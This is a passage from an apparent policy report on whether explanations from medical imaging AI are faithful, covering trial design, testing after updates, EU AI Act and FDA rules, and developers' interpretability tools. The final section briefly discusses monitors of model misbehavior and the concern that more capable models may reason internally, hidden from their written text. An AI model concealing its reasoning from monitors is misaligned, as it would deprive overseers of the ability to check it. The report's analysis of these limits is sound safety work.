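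As a placebo, some participants should see answers with explanations taken from other cases. If doctors did as well with these as with the real explanations, the benefit would come from seeing any picture or reason, not from what it revealed about the model. Another group should see the model's confidence, since a hospital could display a number more cheaply than a heatmap.

A study of over-reliance needs enough wrong answers to give good data, but adding them might make doctors more suspicious than they would be at work. If 8% of answers are wrong, a doctor who reads 100 cases will see about eight errors. Researchers could keep the natural error rate and recruit more doctors. If 200 doctors read 100 cases each, they would make about 1,600 decisions on wrong answers, though these decisions would not be fully independent because each doctor makes several of them.

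Researchers also have to weight mistakes by how much harm they do. Suppose that, in 10,000 cases, showing explanations leads doctors to reject ten more wrong answers and 30 more right ones. This is an improvement only if accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That seems likely if accepting a wrong answer means missing a pneumothorax and rejecting a right one means an unnecessary second look. Researchers should agree on the weights before they see the results, so that they can't choose ones that favor the product.

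### New sites and updates

An update to a model can make its explanations look better without making them more faithful. Before Sadanandan and Behzadan's team fine-tuned MedGemma, its attention peaked inside the radiologists' outline for 7.2% of findings in the CheXlocalize collection. Fine-tuning raised this to as much as 42.9%. Yet on the PadChest films, fine-tuning all layers did not make the model's attention a better guide to which patches mattered. That version answered reworded questions consistently, but in up to 77.9% of cases it gave the same answer with and without the film. A hospital that judged the update by its heatmaps or its consistency would have missed these problems.

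Monitors that use a model's internal activity may also stop working after the model is updated. Mann and colleagues disabled the five units in LLaVA-1.5 that best predicted whether an answer was right, and the model's accuracy at identifying objects fell by 8.3 points. PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL lost at most 1 point even when the researchers disabled about half of the units in the most informative layer. The signals behind correct answers are evidently organized differently in different models, so developers need to test a monitor again whenever they replace the model.

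A hospital could keep a private set of local cases with known answers and run the old and new versions of the model on it before each update. It would also need recent cases, because its patients and scanners change even when the model does not. A contract for a commercial service should let the hospital stay on a fixed version until it has finished testing. Otherwise the provider could change the model without the hospital knowing that its earlier evidence no longer applied.

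### What EU and US rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that AI systems it classes as high-risk are transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", according to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which reproduces and summarizes that part of the law. A provider is usually the developer, and a deployer is an organization that uses the system, such as a hospital. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, robustness and risks and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output.

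Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system.

Neither article requires a provider to prove that an explanation is faithful. A lawyer could argue that an unfaithful heatmap breaches Article 13 because it leads deployers to misinterpret the output. But a provider might also comply without a heatmap, by supplying clear instructions and accuracy figures. Technical standards could settle this, since the law presumes that a system complies if it conforms to an official EU standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, covering quality management, and that the others were still in development.

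Articles 13 and 14 also don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal in July, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission may limit some requirements for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection, and it has until August 2, 2027 to specify which. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply must comply only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A radiology model sold to private hospitals before August 2028 could therefore stay outside these articles as long as its design didn't change significantly.

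Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to cars and certain other products. The EU plans to add corresponding requirements to the laws for those products.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses the output of a high-risk system in a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The July regulation did not postpone this article, so it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only uses listed in Annex III, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency but not medical imaging in general. It is also unclear how useful the right will be before December 2027, when the rules that define high-risk systems start to apply. Even where the article applies, a hospital could probably satisfy it by explaining how its staff reached the decision, without showing which regions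 of the image the model relied on.

US law exempts some decision-support software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images, so a vision-language model that reads X-rays for diagnosis is a device however well its outputs are explained. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this distinction in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026.

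For devices that do need its authorization, the FDA looks mainly at evidence of safety and effectiveness. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers test performance in relevant groups of patients, tell users about limitations and plan for monitoring after release. Its December 2024 guidance describes how developers can get planned updates authorized in advance if they specify how they will test them. In 2021, the FDA and regulators in Canada and Britain published principles that call for attention to how well the person and the AI perform together.

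These documents overlap with the requirements for user trials and for testing after updates. None of them generally requires proof of faithfulness for authorization, and FDA guidance is not binding. If a company advertised that its heatmap showed the reasons for each finding, the FDA could ask for evidence of that claim. Otherwise, a developer could meet the EU and US requirements with a heatmap that nobody had tested for faithfulness.

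### How developers judge their own tools

AI companies, unlike most hospitals, can inspect and alter their models' internals, but even they do not treat explanations as sufficient protection. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding neural networks to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text now support monitors the company runs in production, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift toward practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

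Both teams mainly study language models, and Anthropic's monitors look for misbehavior, not misread X-rays. Their tools could fail for different reasons than heatmaps do. But Lindsey raises a concern that also applies to written explanations. As models become more capable, more of their reasoning may happen internally without appearing in their text. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

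*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words, and a third tries to reconstruct that activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. The researchers therefore used other methods to check the tool's explanations when they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

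A hospital that uses a closed model can test it by editing its own images and checking how the model's answers change. For other evidence, it depends on the developer's tests or on outside evaluators with access to the model.
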